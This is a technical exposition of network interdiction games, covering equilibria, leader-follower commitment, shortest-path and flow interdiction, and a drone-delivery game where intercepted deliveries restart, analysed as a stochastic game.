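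If the interdictors can lengthen arcs by any amount, a pure equilibrium always exists. Each path's length is linear in an interdictor's own effort, so the shortest path length is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave. A general theorem on concave games then applies. If the interdictors can only attack an arc or leave it alone, a pure equilibrium may not exist. In one example, interdictor 2 can attack either of two arcs, d and f. When interdictor 2 attacks d, interdictor 1 does best by attacking two arcs that each take little effort. Interdictor 2 then prefers f, which gives a path length of 1.5 instead of 1. When interdictor 2 attacks f, interdictor 1 prefers to attack a single arc that takes more effort, and interdictor 2 then goes back to d.

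The cycle cannot occur if all the interdictors face the same origin and destination. They then share one objective, and the best joint plan within their separate budgets is an equilibrium, because if any interdictor could improve on it alone, the result would be a better joint plan.

Other equilibria may be much worse. Suppose that an evader can take either of two 10-minute roads, and that each of two interdictors can add one minute to one road. If they lengthen different roads, the journey takes 11 minutes, and neither wants to change. But doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because if only one interdictor lengthens a road, the evader takes the other road. The two equilibria have different values, and they are not interchangeable, because if one interdictor lengthens a road and the other does nothing, the idle interdictor would rather lengthen the remaining road.

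Sreekumaran and colleagues give a similar example with two evaders, in which all arcs start with length 0 and the equilibrium where nobody attacks is the worst possible outcome for the two interdictors together. They measure such losses by the price of anarchy, which is the best total a central planner could achieve divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. Here the price of anarchy is infinite.

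## Does it matter who moves first?

In the games so far, neither player sees the other's strategy before choosing their own. Real interdictors often cannot hide their strategy, because anyone who watches a road for a few months learns how often it has a checkpoint. A leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, models this situation. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it before responding. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called ARMOR that uses this model to schedule police checkpoints on the roads to the terminals of Los Angeles airport.

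In a leader-follower equilibrium, the follower plays a best response to every commitment the leader might make, and the leader picks the commitment that gives it the highest payoff given those responses. Under the most common definition, a follower with several best responses picks the one the leader prefers.

The follower may see only the leader's probabilities, or also the choice drawn from them. *Network Security Games with Probabilistic Evasion* (2017) gives the usual reason for assuming that an evader sees only the probabilities. An evader who can choose the day of the crossing has time to study past patrols, but cannot know which nodes the interdictor will draw that day.

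### Showing the odds

In a finite zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by moving first and revealing its mixed strategy. If the interdictor leads with mixed strategy x, the evader's best response minimizes y^T M x, so the interdictor's best commitment yields the max-min. If the evader leads, the result is the min-max. By the minimax theorem, both equal the value of the game, so the leader gets the same expected payoff as in simultaneous play. The best commitments are the security strategies. Ties do not matter, because responses that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader.

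In the two-route network with p_a = 0.8, the interdictor can therefore announce that it will wait at a with probability 5/7 and still get 12.86 minutes. An evader who knows this probability no longer needs to choose its route at random, provided that the interdictor keeps to it.

The proof does not cover games in which an intercepted evader starts again until one attempt succeeds.

### Showing the draw

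Revealing the choice itself hurts the leader, who then gets only what a fixed choice guarantees. That is 12 minutes for an interdictor who waits at a and 14 for an evader who takes route A.

| What the follower sees | Expected delivery time | Chance of capture, if only capture counts |
|---|---|---|
| The interdictor's node | 12 minutes | 0 |
| Only the leader's odds | 12.86 minutes | 0.308 |
| The evader's route | 14 minutes | 0.5 |

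The interdictor loses 0.86 minutes if the evader sees its choice before moving, and the evader loses 1.14 minutes if the interdictor sees its path first. In the capture game, the evader can always avoid an interdictor it sees unless some node lies on every path. If the game has a pure equilibrium, as the time game does when p_a is at most 0.4, neither player loses anything by being seen.

The draw may also leak only some of the time, so suppose the evader has probability s of learning the interdictor's node before setting out. If the interdictor keeps to the odds of 5/7, an informed evader needs 11.43 minutes on average and an uninformed one 12.86, so each ten-percentage-point increase in s shortens the average trip by about nine seconds. When s is above 0.6, the average falls below 12 minutes, and the interdictor does better by always waiting at node a, which requires no secrecy.

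### Barriers that everyone can see

A patrol can move every night, but a demolished bridge or a concrete barrier stays where it is. Drawing its position by lottery doesn't help, because the evader soon finds out where it is. Shortest-path interdiction models such fixed obstacles. The interdictor attacks arcs first, and the evader then takes the shortest path through what is left. As before, an attack on arc e (z_e = 1) adds d_e to its normal length c_e. If the attack costs r_e and the budget is R, the interdictor's problem is

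max over z of (min over paths h of Σ_{e on h} (c_e + d_e z_e)), subject to Σ_e r_e z_e ≤ R

Suppose two roads lead from O to D, one taking 10 minutes and the other 12, and the interdictor has one barrier that adds 8 minutes. The interdictor does best to put it on the shorter road. The evader then takes the other road and arrives in 12 minutes, only two minutes later than without the barrier.

Fulkerson and Harding (1977), in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*, studied an interdictor who can lengthen arcs by any amount. With 8 minutes of delay to divide, this interdictor adds 2 to the shorter road to make the roads equal, then splits the other 6 evenly, so both roads take 15 minutes. Fulkerson and Harding showed that the general problem is equivalent to a minimum-cost flow problem solved over a range of flow sizes. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based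 Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* describes the solution as leaving a family of equally short paths across a minimum cut, like the two roads here.

Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, treated attacks as all or nothing, which makes the problem NP-hard. They turned the max-min into a single maximisation by giving each node i a number π_i, with π_O = 0, and requiring π_j − π_i ≤ c_e + d_e z_e for every arc e from i to j. Adding up these conditions along any path from O to D shows that π_D cannot exceed the length of that path, and by linear programming duality the largest possible π_D equals the length of the shortest one. The interdictor can therefore choose the attacks and the numbers π together to maximise π_D. They also developed methods that split the problem into smaller ones and ran orders of magnitude faster than solving the single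 program directly.

Destroying an arc is harder to model than delaying it. Destruction can be treated as a very long delay, but *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026) cites Israeli and Wood's warning that long delays make the program hard to solve and short ones make it wrong. Solvers start from a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractions of an attack. In the two-road example, a delay of d minutes gives a relaxed answer of 11 + d/2 minutes, provided d is at least 2. If the delay is 1,000 minutes, the relaxed answer is 511 minutes, which is almost useless as an estimate of the true answer, 12. If the delay is only 1 minute, the program gives 11 minutes instead of 12 for closing the shorter road. For destroyed arcs, Israeli and Wood recommend searching instead for attacks that hit every path on a growing list, a step that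 needs no delays.

The fractions can also be used as probabilities. If the barrier can move every night and the evader knows only how often it stands on each road, the interdictor can put it on the shorter road with probability 5/8. The average delay is then 5 minutes on that road and 3 on the other, so both take an average of 15 minutes, as in Fulkerson and Harding's version. Hiding the barrier's nightly position raises the evader's average travel time from 12 minutes to 15 and also makes the problem easier to solve.

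Holzmann and Smith (2021), in *The Shortest Path Interdiction Problem with Randomized Interdiction Strategies*, studied an interdictor who randomizes and may attack the same arc several times. Linear programming solves their problem if every further attack on an arc adds the same delay. Otherwise it is strongly NP-hard in general, because the average number of attacks no longer determines the average delay. Suppose one attack on a road delays the evader by 1 minute and two attacks delay the evader by 4. Attacking once every night gives an average delay of 1 minute, while tossing a coin each night between no attack and two gives 2 minutes, although both strategies average one attack a night. Holzmann's dissertation, *Network Interdiction under Uncertainty* (2019), mentions ticket inspections on public transport as a case in which evaders know the odds of a check but not its location.

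Unequal attack costs are another difficulty. With a budget of 10 and attacks that cost 6 each, the interdictor can make only one attack, but the relaxed program allows 5/6 of an attack on each of two arcs. No lottery over plans within the budget achieves that. The NP-hard contested-routes game of Černý and colleagues has a budget of this kind.

### How much randomising gains against a flow

In the two-route network, hiding the draw gains the interdictor only about 7 percent, since the evader has to make the journey anyway. The gain can be much larger when the payoff is the amount of goods that gets through. In *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin compared an interdictor who removes Γ arcs openly with one who picks them at random and reveals only the probabilities. They proved that the flow surviving open removal is at most Γ + 1 times the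 flow surviving random removal.

Networks can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose 100 roads, each with room for one truckload, lead from O to a depot, and five roads of unlimited capacity lead from the depot to D. The interdictor can close four roads. Openly closing four of the five roads to D achieves nothing, because the remaining road can carry everything. The best open plan is to close four of the first hundred, which lets 96 loads through. If the interdictor instead secretly closes four of the five roads to D at random, each of the five has a one-in-five chance of being open, so only 20 loads arrive on average, however the shipper divides them. The ratio is 4.8, just under the limit of 5.

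The interdictor also does as well with the lottery as if it could see the shipper's plan in advance. The shipper gains nothing by randomising, because the average of several flows is a flow that does at least as well. If the interdictor could see the plan, the shipper would send 20 loads down each of the five roads, and the interdictor would close four of them and let 20 loads through, the same number as with the lottery.

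The shipper's best plan may be hard to compute. If the interdictor removes a single arc, a linear program finds it. If the interdictor removes two or more and every load on a broken path is lost, the problem is NP-hard. Bertsimas and his co-authors therefore give a simple approximation that limits every arc to θ loads, finds the largest flow under this limit and subtracts Γθ, the most the interdictor can destroy. They choose the θ that makes the result largest. In the example, θ = 20 gives 100 − 80 = 20, which is the exact answer. For two removed arcs, the true value is at most 4/3 of the approximation.

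### When commitment steers the follower

In a zero-sum game, the follower always picks what is worst for the leader, so the leader can't steer the follower anywhere useful. When interests only partly conflict, commitment can help. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
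| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose simultaneously, the leader picks a, which is better than b whatever the follower does. The follower therefore picks c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin toss between a and b, c and d are equally good for the follower, and the leader gets 2.5 on average if the follower picks d. Playing b slightly more than half the time makes the follower strictly prefer d and lowers the leader's average payoff only slightly.

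Korzhyk and colleagues studied when moving first matters in security games, where a defender guards some targets and an attacker picks one. Guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but not necessarily by the same amount. The paper proves that if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching can then safely play the best commitment. Checkpoints meet this condition because each covers one place, but air marshals don't because they have to fly a complete tour.

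In a game that violates the condition, one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 together or two other targets that never tempt the attacker:

| | Target 1, guarded | Target 1, unguarded | Target 2, guarded | Target 2, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 | 9 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

With simultaneous moves, the defender always guards targets 1 and 2 together, the attacker prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender instead commits to guarding them only half the time, both targets are worth 3.5 to the attacker, and an attack on target 1 gives the defender 9.5. The commitment helps because it makes target 1 as attractive as target 2. If the defender could guard target 2 alone, it would guard target 2 all the time and target 1 two-thirds of the time, which is both the best commitment and an equilibrium strategy.

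Commitment and equilibrium strategies can also differ when the attacker strikes several targets at once, even if guards can cover any single target. A visible guard may deter an attack on a sensitive target, while a defender who cannot influence the attacker would rather place the guard where it limits the damage more. In experiments on games without the condition on groups of targets, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the two strategies rarely differed with a single attack but differed in a relatively large share of games with several attacks.

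Attack costs have a similar effect in network games. *Solving Non-Zero Sum Multiagent Network Flow Security Games with Attack Costs* (Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara, 2012) considers an evader who sends convoys over a network while an adversary watches and then attacks. In an example with two separate paths, an attack does 102 units of harm on the top path and 3 on the bottom one. If attacks are free, the evader sends 3/105 of the traffic along the top path in equilibrium. If an attack on the top path costs the adversary 100, the share rises to 103/105, because the evader must make both attacks equally attractive. The adversary's probability of attacking each path stays the same, and the expected harm remains about 2.91.

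An evader who commits can do much better. Sending slightly less than 103/105 of the traffic along the top path makes the adversary strictly prefer to attack the bottom one, where an attack does only about 0.06 units of harm. At exactly 103/105 the adversary is indifferent and might attack the top path, doing about 100 units of harm. Okamoto and colleagues therefore reject the usual assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The evader cannot always avoid a tie by shifting traffic, because some networks have only one path.

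Security strategies and equilibrium strategies can differ too, as they did in Hong's game. A security game from Korzhyk and colleagues has three targets, which can be treated as three separate routes. The evader cares only about being caught, but the interdictor values a capture at 1 on the first route, 2 on the second and 3 on the third. The interdictor can guarantee 6/11 by watching the routes with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. But the evader would then take the third route, and the interdictor would want to watch that route more. In equilibrium the interdictor watches each route with probability 1/3. This also earns 6/11 on average, but it guarantees only 1/3, because the evader could switch to the first route without being caught more often.

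### When one side has the wrong map

An evader who moves second may still choose badly if their map is wrong. Suppose three roads take 10, 12 and 20 minutes, and the evader believes the third takes 11. The mistake is harmless until the interdictor puts up a barrier that adds 8 minutes to the first road. The evader then takes the third road and needs 20 minutes, while a well-informed evader would take the second and need 12. *Shortest path network interdiction with asymmetric information* (2008) studies shortest-path interdiction in which the two sides know different things.

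In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026), the evader uses a machine-learning model to estimate travel costs from past data. The interdictor knows both the true costs and the estimates, and attacks first. The evader sees the attacks and takes the path with the lowest estimated cost. The model can be trained to make its estimates as accurate as possible, or trained with decision-focused learning, which penalises only estimates that lead to a bad choice of path.

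Decision-focused learning can leave errors uncorrected that matter once the interdictor acts. Suppose two paths cost 5 and 6, and the model estimates 5 and 10. Training does not correct the error because the model ranks the paths correctly. If the interdictor then adds 3 to the first path, the true costs are 8 and 6 but the estimates are 8 and 10, so the evader still takes the first path when the second is better. With an interdictor, the model therefore has to estimate the differences between path costs accurately, as well as their ranking.

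Hartmann and Naghizadeh tested this on a grid with 70 possible paths, where the interdictor could attack 5 of the 40 arcs. They measured how much more the evader's path cost than the best one available. When the costs followed a pattern too complex for the model to learn well, decision-focused learning beat accuracy training if there was no interdictor, but did about 13 percentage points worse if there was one. After training on networks with simulated attacks, decision-focused learning beat accuracy training by about 3 points when the simulated attacks were random and by about 6 when they were the worst possible.

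On Anaheim's road network, which has 914 arcs, the results were less clear. In the harder of two settings, even ordinary decision-focused learning beat accuracy training by about 100 points against an interdictor, but in the easier one accuracy training beat every other method. Hartmann and Naghizadeh ran only five simulations per setting, all with artificial costs, so the experiments support the warning about decision-focused learning but do not show how often it matters.

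The interdictor may also be the player who doesn't know the whole network. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) builds on a model by Borrero and colleagues in which the players meet repeatedly. In each round the interdictor blocks at most k known arcs, the evader takes a path that avoids them, and the interdictor learns the arcs on that path and their costs. Borrero and colleagues showed that if the evader always takes the shortest available path, an interdictor who always blocks the most damaging arcs known so far eventually does as well as one who knew the whole network from the start, and the total loss from learning is finite.

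Always taking the shortest path can be a mistake for the evader. Suppose the shortest path runs from O through m and n to D, and each of its three arcs takes 3 minutes. There are also 7-minute arcs from m to D and from O to n, and a direct road from O to D that takes 30 minutes. The interdictor starts with no map, learns which arcs exist by seeing the evader use them, and can block two. If the evader takes the 9-minute path in the first round, the interdictor can block its first and last arcs in the second. Only the direct road is then left, and the two journeys take 39 minutes in total. If the evader instead goes from O to m and straight to D in the first round, the interdictor learns only those two arcs. The evader can then go through n in the second round, and the two journeys take 10 minutes each, or 20 in total.

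Ketkov and Prokopyev proved that, under a mild assumption, the evader's best plan for two rounds against an interdictor without a map is either to take the shortest available path each time or, as in this example, to use two different paths that each share arcs with the shortest one. If the interdictor may already know part of the network, finding the evader's best plan is NP-hard even for two rounds. Their heuristic for longer games consistently did better than always taking the shortest path on several kinds of artificial networks, including when the interdictor's observations were noisy.

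## What happens when an intercepted evader has to start again?

In Sanjab and colleagues' 2017 game, a delivery can lose at most one drone, because the police clear the path after the first interception. In their 2019 game, nobody clears the path, so every replacement drone faces the same danger until one arrives.

Suppose that the interdictor stays at node n and the evader keeps to a path h that passes n. Each drone gets past n with probability 1 − p_n, so the vendor loses exactly k drones with probability

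p_n^k (1 − p_n)

This is the geometric distribution, and its mean is p_n/(1 − p_n). Each lost drone costs f^h(n) minutes of flight and t_a minutes of re-handling, and the drone that gets through takes f^h(D) minutes. The expected delivery time is therefore

f^h(D) + p_n/(1 − p_n) · (f^h(n) + t_a)

The same formula follows from treating an interception as a return to the start. If E is the expected delivery time, then

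E = (1 − p_n) f^h(D) + p_n (f^h(n) + t_a + E)

because after a loss the vendor is back where it began, with the same expected time ahead. Solving for E gives the formula above.

The average number of lost drones is 1 when p_n = 0.5 and 19 when p_n = 0.95, and it grows without bound as p_n approaches 1. On route A of the two-route network, with the interdictor always at a and no re-handling time, a delivery takes 30 minutes on average. One in five takes only 10 minutes, but about one in nine loses ten or more drones and takes at least an hour.

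### When the evader knows the interdictor's node

Sanjab and colleagues set up the 2019 game as a leader-follower game. In its simplest version, the interdictor commits to one node and the evader sees which one before choosing a path.

Let h_s be the shortest path from O to D. An interdictor at a node off this path achieves nothing, because the evader takes h_s undisturbed. If the interdictor is at a node n on h_s, the evader has only two replies worth considering. One is to stay on h_s and accept the losses. The other is to take h_n, the shortest path that avoids n. Any other path through n reaches both n and D no sooner than h_s does, so it cannot be better. The evader picks the quicker of the two replies, and the interdictor picks the node on h_s for which the quicker reply takes longest:

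max over n on h_s of min( f^{h_s}(D) + p_n/(1 − p_n) · (f^{h_s}(n) + t_a), f^{h_n}(D) )

This is Theorem 1 in the 2019 paper. Sanjab and colleagues divide the nodes of h_s into those where the evader stays and those where the evader detours, find the best node in each group, and compare the two.

In the two-route network with p_a = 0.8, staying on route A would take 30 minutes, so the evader takes route B and arrives in 12. The interdictor delays the evader by two minutes without intercepting a drone. The evader would stay on A only if 5p_a/(1 − p_a) ≤ 2, which means p_a ≤ 2/7, or about 0.29. When the police clear the path after one attack, the threshold is 0.4, so the possibility of repeated losses makes the evader give up the shortest route at a lower p_a.

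Sanjab and colleagues also give data for their ten-node graph. They drew the travel times at random and set t_a = 5. The shortest path goes through nodes 3, 5 and 8 and takes 16.76 time units. Their data give these times for an interdictor at each of its threat nodes:

| Interdictor at | Attack success probability | Expected time on the shortest path | Length of the best detour |
|---|---|---|---|
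| 3 | 0.5 | 25.2 | 18.07 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 34.7 | 17.16 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 86.7 | 17.68 |

The evader detours in all three cases, so the interdictor should choose node 3, which is the hardest to avoid, although attacks there are the least likely of the three to succeed. The delivery then takes 18.07.

### When the evader knows only the odds

An interdictor who hides its position can do better. In the second version of the 2019 game, the interdictor commits to a probability distribution x over nodes, and the evader sees the probabilities but not which nodes are drawn. Each time a drone passes node n, the interdictor stops it with probability x_n p_n.

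The evader's problem is now a Markov decision process, which is a model of repeated choice under chance. At each step the system is in some state, the decision-maker picks an action, and the state and the action together determine the cost and the odds of the next state. Here the state is the drone's current node, and the action is the choice of the next node k. The flight from node s to node k takes t(s,k) minutes. With probability 1 − x_k p_k the drone continues from k, and with probability x_k p_k the vendor loses it and starts again from O after t_a minutes. If V(s) is the shortest expected time from s to D, then V(D) = 0 and, at every other node,

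V(s) = min over k of [ t(s,k) + (1 − x_k p_k) V(k) + x_k p_k (t_a + V(O)) ]

The expected delivery time is V(O). This equation differs from an ordinary shortest-path calculation only in the term V(O) on the right, which makes the time from every node depend on the time from the start.

The best next node depends only on where the drone is, not on how many drones the vendor has already lost, so the evader takes the same path again after each interception. The ten-node graph allows 216 rules for choosing the next node at each node but only 18 paths from O to D, so Sanjab and colleagues calculate the expected time on all 18 and choose the path with the shortest.

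That calculation has a simple form. Let s_h be the probability that a single drone on path h gets all the way to D, and let r_n be the probability that it gets as far as n and is lost there. The vendor then loses r_n/s_h drones at node n on average, so the expected time is

f^h(D) + Σ_n (r_n/s_h)(f^h(n) + t_a)

To find the interdictor's best lottery, Sanjab and colleagues used pattern search, which tries small changes to the probabilities and keeps those that help. The search ended with probabilities of 0.48 for node 5, 0.31 for node 8 and 0.21 for node 9. The evader's best reply is the path through nodes 3, 6 and 9. It takes 21.11 time units, over four more than the shortest path, but the drone is at risk only at node 9, where the interdictor stops it with probability 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084. The expected delivery time is about 23, compared with 18.07 when the evader can see the interdictor's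 node. Against the same lottery, the shortest path would have an expected time of 29.

Pattern search does not guarantee the best answer, and it did not find the best one here. If the interdictor also attacks node 3, which lies on all three of the shortest paths, and chooses nodes 3, 5, 8 and 9 with probabilities 0.17, 0.34, 0.29 and 0.20, the formula above gives an expected time of at least 23.58 on each of the 18 paths.

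The model also treats attacks at different nodes as independent. A drone that passes node 5 and then node 8 can be attacked at both, as if the interdictor drew a new position while the drone was in the air. An interdictor who draws one position for each drone can attack it at only one of these nodes. The two models give the same results whenever each path has at most one node that the interdictor uses.

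### Three rules for the replacement

How much time an interdictor costs the evader depends on what each side may change after an interception. Consider two identical routes, each taking 10 minutes, with one threat node at minute 5 where attacks succeed with probability 0.5, and no re-handling time. By symmetry, each side does best to choose a route with a fair coin. Three rules for what happens next give three different values:

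- If the police clear the path after the first attack, the vendor loses a drone with probability 1/4 and then 5 minutes with it, so the expected time is 10 + 5/4 = 11.25 minutes.
- If each side tosses its coin once and keeps to the result, they are on different routes half the time, and the delivery takes 10 minutes. Otherwise they stay on the same route until a drone gets through, which takes 15 minutes on average. The expected time is 12.5 minutes.
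- If both sides toss again for each new drone, every drone fails with probability 1/4. The vendor loses 1/3 of a drone on average, and the expected time is 10 + 5/3 = 11.67 minutes.

The evader does worse when both sides keep their initial random choices, because if those choices are unlucky for the evader, every later drone faces the same danger. Choosing again at random gives each replacement a new chance to avoid the interdictor.

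When attacks rarely succeed, the rule hardly matters, since second interceptions are rare. When attacks usually succeed, it matters more than anything else in the model:

| Attack success probability | Police clear the path | Both draw again for each drone | Both keep their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.25 | 10.26 | 10.28 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 11.67 | 12.50 |
| 0.9 | 12.25 | 14.09 | 32.50 |
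| 1 | 12.50 | 15.00 | unlimited |

The two-route network shows how the rule also changes the best odds:

| Rule | Evader on A | Interdictor at a | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police clear the path | 0.429 | 0.714 | 12.86 minutes |
| Both draw again for each drone | 0.356 | 0.539 | 13.80 minutes |
| Both keep their first choice | 0.231 | 0.308 | 16.15 minutes |

The more often the evader can lose drones at node a, the less it uses route A, and the less often the interdictor has to be at a to deter it. With a re-handling time of one hour, the three values are 31.4, 40.4 and 64.2 minutes.

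An evader who is free to change routes should draw a route at random again for each drone, rather than accept the rule in which both players keep their choices. Each attempt is then independent of the last, so the interdictor does no better by staying put than by moving. On the two identical routes, the expected time is then 11.67 minutes whatever the interdictor does.

If the interdictor cannot move, a vendor that loses a drone on one route knows where the interdictor is and can send the replacement along the other route without risk. The expected time falls to 11.25 minutes, the same as if the police had cleared the path. The interdictor can keep it at 11.67 minutes only if they can reach the other route before the replacement does, which is implausible when t_a is zero and the two sites are far apart.

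Washburn (2006), in *Continuous Network Interdiction*, notes that models with several interdiction attempts usually assume that something, such as the cycle of night and day, separates the attempts and makes them independent. This assumption fits smugglers who cross once a night better than a drone operator who launches a replacement within minutes.

### Is the 2019 solution a saddle point?

Sanjab and colleagues make two claims in a footnote that do not hold for the game they describe. The first is that their solution, a mixed strategy for the interdictor and a single path for the evader, is a saddle point of the underlying zero-sum game. The second is that a linear program could also find the saddle point if both players used mixed strategies.

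In the ten-node example, the evader always takes the path through nodes 3, 6 and 9. If the evader keeps to it and the interdictor switches to attacking node 9 every time, the expected delivery time rises from 23 to 34.9. The two strategies therefore form a leader-follower equilibrium, in which the interdictor has committed to its attack probabilities and cannot deviate, but not a saddle point, because the interdictor would gain by deviating.

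Letting the evader choose the path by lottery does not repair this if the evader draws once and then keeps the path while the interdictor draws again for every drone. On the two identical routes, suppose that the interdictor attacks route A with probability x each time. An evader who keeps to A loses each drone with probability x/2, so the expected time is

10 + 5x/(2 − x)

The time is 10 minutes at x = 0, 11.67 at x = 0.5 and 15 at x = 1. The curve is convex because each loss exposes one more drone to the same danger, so raising x from 0.5 to 1 adds twice as much time as raising it from 0 to 0.5.

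If the interdictor commits to x, the evader takes the route that is attacked less often, so the interdictor's best choice is x = 0.5 and the max-min is 11.67 minutes. If the evader commits to a lottery over the routes and the interdictor knows its odds, the interdictor does best to attack the same route every time. With even odds, the expected time is the average of 10 and 15, or 12.5 minutes. Any other lottery uses one route more than half the time, and the interdictor can push the average above 12.5 by always attacking that route. The min-max is therefore 12.5 minutes, which is higher than the max-min, so the game has no saddle point. The minimax theorem does not apply because it requires the payoff to be concave in the maximiser's choice, and here it is convex.

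The game has a value again if the interdictor can keep its choice too. An interdictor who tosses a coin once and then attacks the same route every time guarantees 12.5 minutes against an evader who keeps one path. The linear program in the footnote would solve this game, since each cell of its matrix pairs one fixed path with one fixed node. Sanjab and colleagues' own method is meant to find a different value. In the two-route network, the linear program gives 16.15 minutes, while the best commitment with repeated draws gives 13.80.

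### Does the interdictor's objective jump?

Sanjab and colleagues say they use pattern search because the interdictor's objective is discontinuous. A tiny change in x can make the evader switch to a completely different path, so they argue that an exact optimum may be unattainable.

If every p_n is below 1, the evader's shortest expected time is continuous in x, even where the best path changes abruptly. The chance of getting through on any path then never reaches zero, so each path's expected time is continuous in x. The evader takes the smallest of these times, and the minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. Where the evader switches paths, the old and new paths have the same expected time.

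On the two identical routes, the evader takes A when x is just below 0.5 and B when it is just above. The expected time is 11.62 minutes at x = 0.49, 11.67 at 0.5 and 11.62 at 0.51. It is continuous in x, with a sharp corner at 0.5. Since the set of probability distributions over nodes is compact and the objective is continuous, a best commitment always exists.

The search is hard because the objective has corners wherever the evader switches paths, so methods that follow a slope can get stuck. The objective also need not be concave when a path has several threat nodes. These two features are enough to explain why the search in the ten-node example stopped short of the best lottery. If the two players value the same delay differently, the payoff can also jump when the evader switches paths, because a switch that makes no difference to the evader may matter to the interdictor.

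### A game that returns to its own beginning

When both sides draw again for each drone, the game does have a saddle point. In a footnote to the 2017 paper, Sanjab and colleagues suggested relaxing the clearing assumption by letting the whole game repeat after every successful attack. They left this to future work, though the tools for it had existed since the 1950s.

Let v be the value of the game at O, before the first drone leaves. After an interception the players are at O again with the same choices, so the expected time still to come is again v. If the evader takes path h and the interdictor attacks node n, the drone gets through with probability 1 − l_hn p_n, and otherwise the vendor has lost f^h(n) + t_a minutes and still has v ahead. So v must satisfy

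v = val[ (1 − l_hn p_n) f^h(D) + l_hn p_n (f^h(n) + t_a + v) ]

where val stands for the value of the matrix game with these entries. The unknown v appears on both sides, so a single matrix game does not determine it.

With two identical routes, the matrix entry is 7.5 + 0.5v when the players choose the same route and 10 when they choose different routes. If each player chooses by tossing a fair coin, v = (17.5 + 0.5v)/2, so v = 35/3, or about 11.67 minutes, as before.

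*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced games of this kind. The players move among positions and play a matrix game in each. The payoffs and the odds of the next position depend on both players' choices. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), this was the first general model of a game that unfolds over time. The restart game is a small example with a single position, O.

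Shapley assumed that play has a positive chance of stopping after every round, whatever the players do. The restart game meets this condition when every p_n is below 1, since each drone then has some chance of arriving. Raising the guess for v by one minute raises each entry of the matrix by l_hn p_n minutes, which is at most p, the largest attack success probability. The value of a matrix game never changes by more than the largest change in its entries, so the right-hand side rises by at most p minutes, which is less than one. Each time the right-hand side replaces the guess, the error is therefore multiplied by at most p, and the guesses converge to the only solution.

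For the two-route network, the guesses start at 10 minutes and rise to 12.67, 13.46, 13.69 and so on up to 13.80. Ten minutes is the delivery time without an interdictor. The second guess, 12.67, is the value when only the first drone is at risk and the vendor can safely send a replacement along the shortest route. The third, 13.46, is the value when only the first two drones are at risk, and so on.

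Once v is known, each player can play optimally by using the same lottery in every attempt, one that is optimal in the matrix game with v filled in. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012) calls such strategies stationary because they ignore the history of play. Against a stationary opponent, neither the evader's memory of where earlier drones were lost nor the interdictor's memory of earlier paths is any help.

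Either player can also announce its optimal mixed strategy at no loss. If the interdictor commits to its optimal mixed strategy, the evader can do no better than v, and it can achieve v by always taking one well-chosen path. A leader-follower calculation in which the interdictor draws one position for each drone therefore gives the correct expected time, even though the evader always takes the same path. At a saddle point, the evader must also draw a new path for each attempt.

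With one draw for each drone, the interdictor's best commitment also needs no pattern search. To hold the evader to at least T minutes, the interdictor needs a lottery x that satisfies, for every path h,

Σ_n l_hn x_n p_n (f^h(n) + t_a + T − f^h(D)) ≥ T − f^h(D)

For a fixed T, these conditions are linear in x, so a linear program can check whether such a lottery exists. Repeating the check for higher and lower values of T narrows the range that contains v.

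However, a single linear program cannot compute v. In the two-route network, v is the irrational number (86 + 4√91)/9, a root of 9v² − 172v + 660 = 0, while a linear program with rational data always has a rational optimal value. Hansen and colleagues allow for irrational values by having their algorithms return a polynomial and an interval that contains exactly one of its roots. They prove that the running time is polynomial when the number of positions is fixed, and this game has only one position. The time still grows with the number of choices in each position, and the choices here include every path.

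### When an attack never fails

If p_n = 1 at some node, Shapley's condition fails, because a pair of choices can then send the evader back to O with certainty. In 1957, Hugh Everett studied what he called recursive games, which do not require that condition and have no payoff until play stops.

The restart game does not look like this, since the vendor loses time with every drone, but Hansen and colleagues describe a conversion that works whenever Shapley's condition holds. It removes the payment from each round and, when play stops, charges the payment for that round divided by the chance of stopping. For a path h that passes the interdictor's node n, the charge comes to

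f^h(D) + p_n/(1 − p_n) · (f^h(n) + t_a)

This is the 2019 formula for players who never change their choices. The game with fresh draws therefore has the same value as one in which lost drones add no time, but the vendor's loss is the full 2019 delivery time for the path and node in use when a drone gets through.

Everett proved that every recursive game with finitely many positions and choices has a value, and that each player has stationary strategies that guarantee a result arbitrarily close to that value. *Uniform Value for Recursive Games with Compact Actions* (2016) contrasts this with stochastic games in general, where near-optimal play usually has to depend on the whole history.

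A player may be able to guarantee a result close to the game's value but not the value itself. *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (Yu, 2014) gives a two-choice example, due to Everett, that is easy to read as an interdiction game. Every night a fugitive either hides or runs for the border, and a pursuer either guards the border or searches the hideout. The pursuer catches a fugitive who runs while the border is guarded or hides during a search. A fugitive who runs during a search escapes. If the fugitive hides while the pursuer guards the border, they play again the next night.

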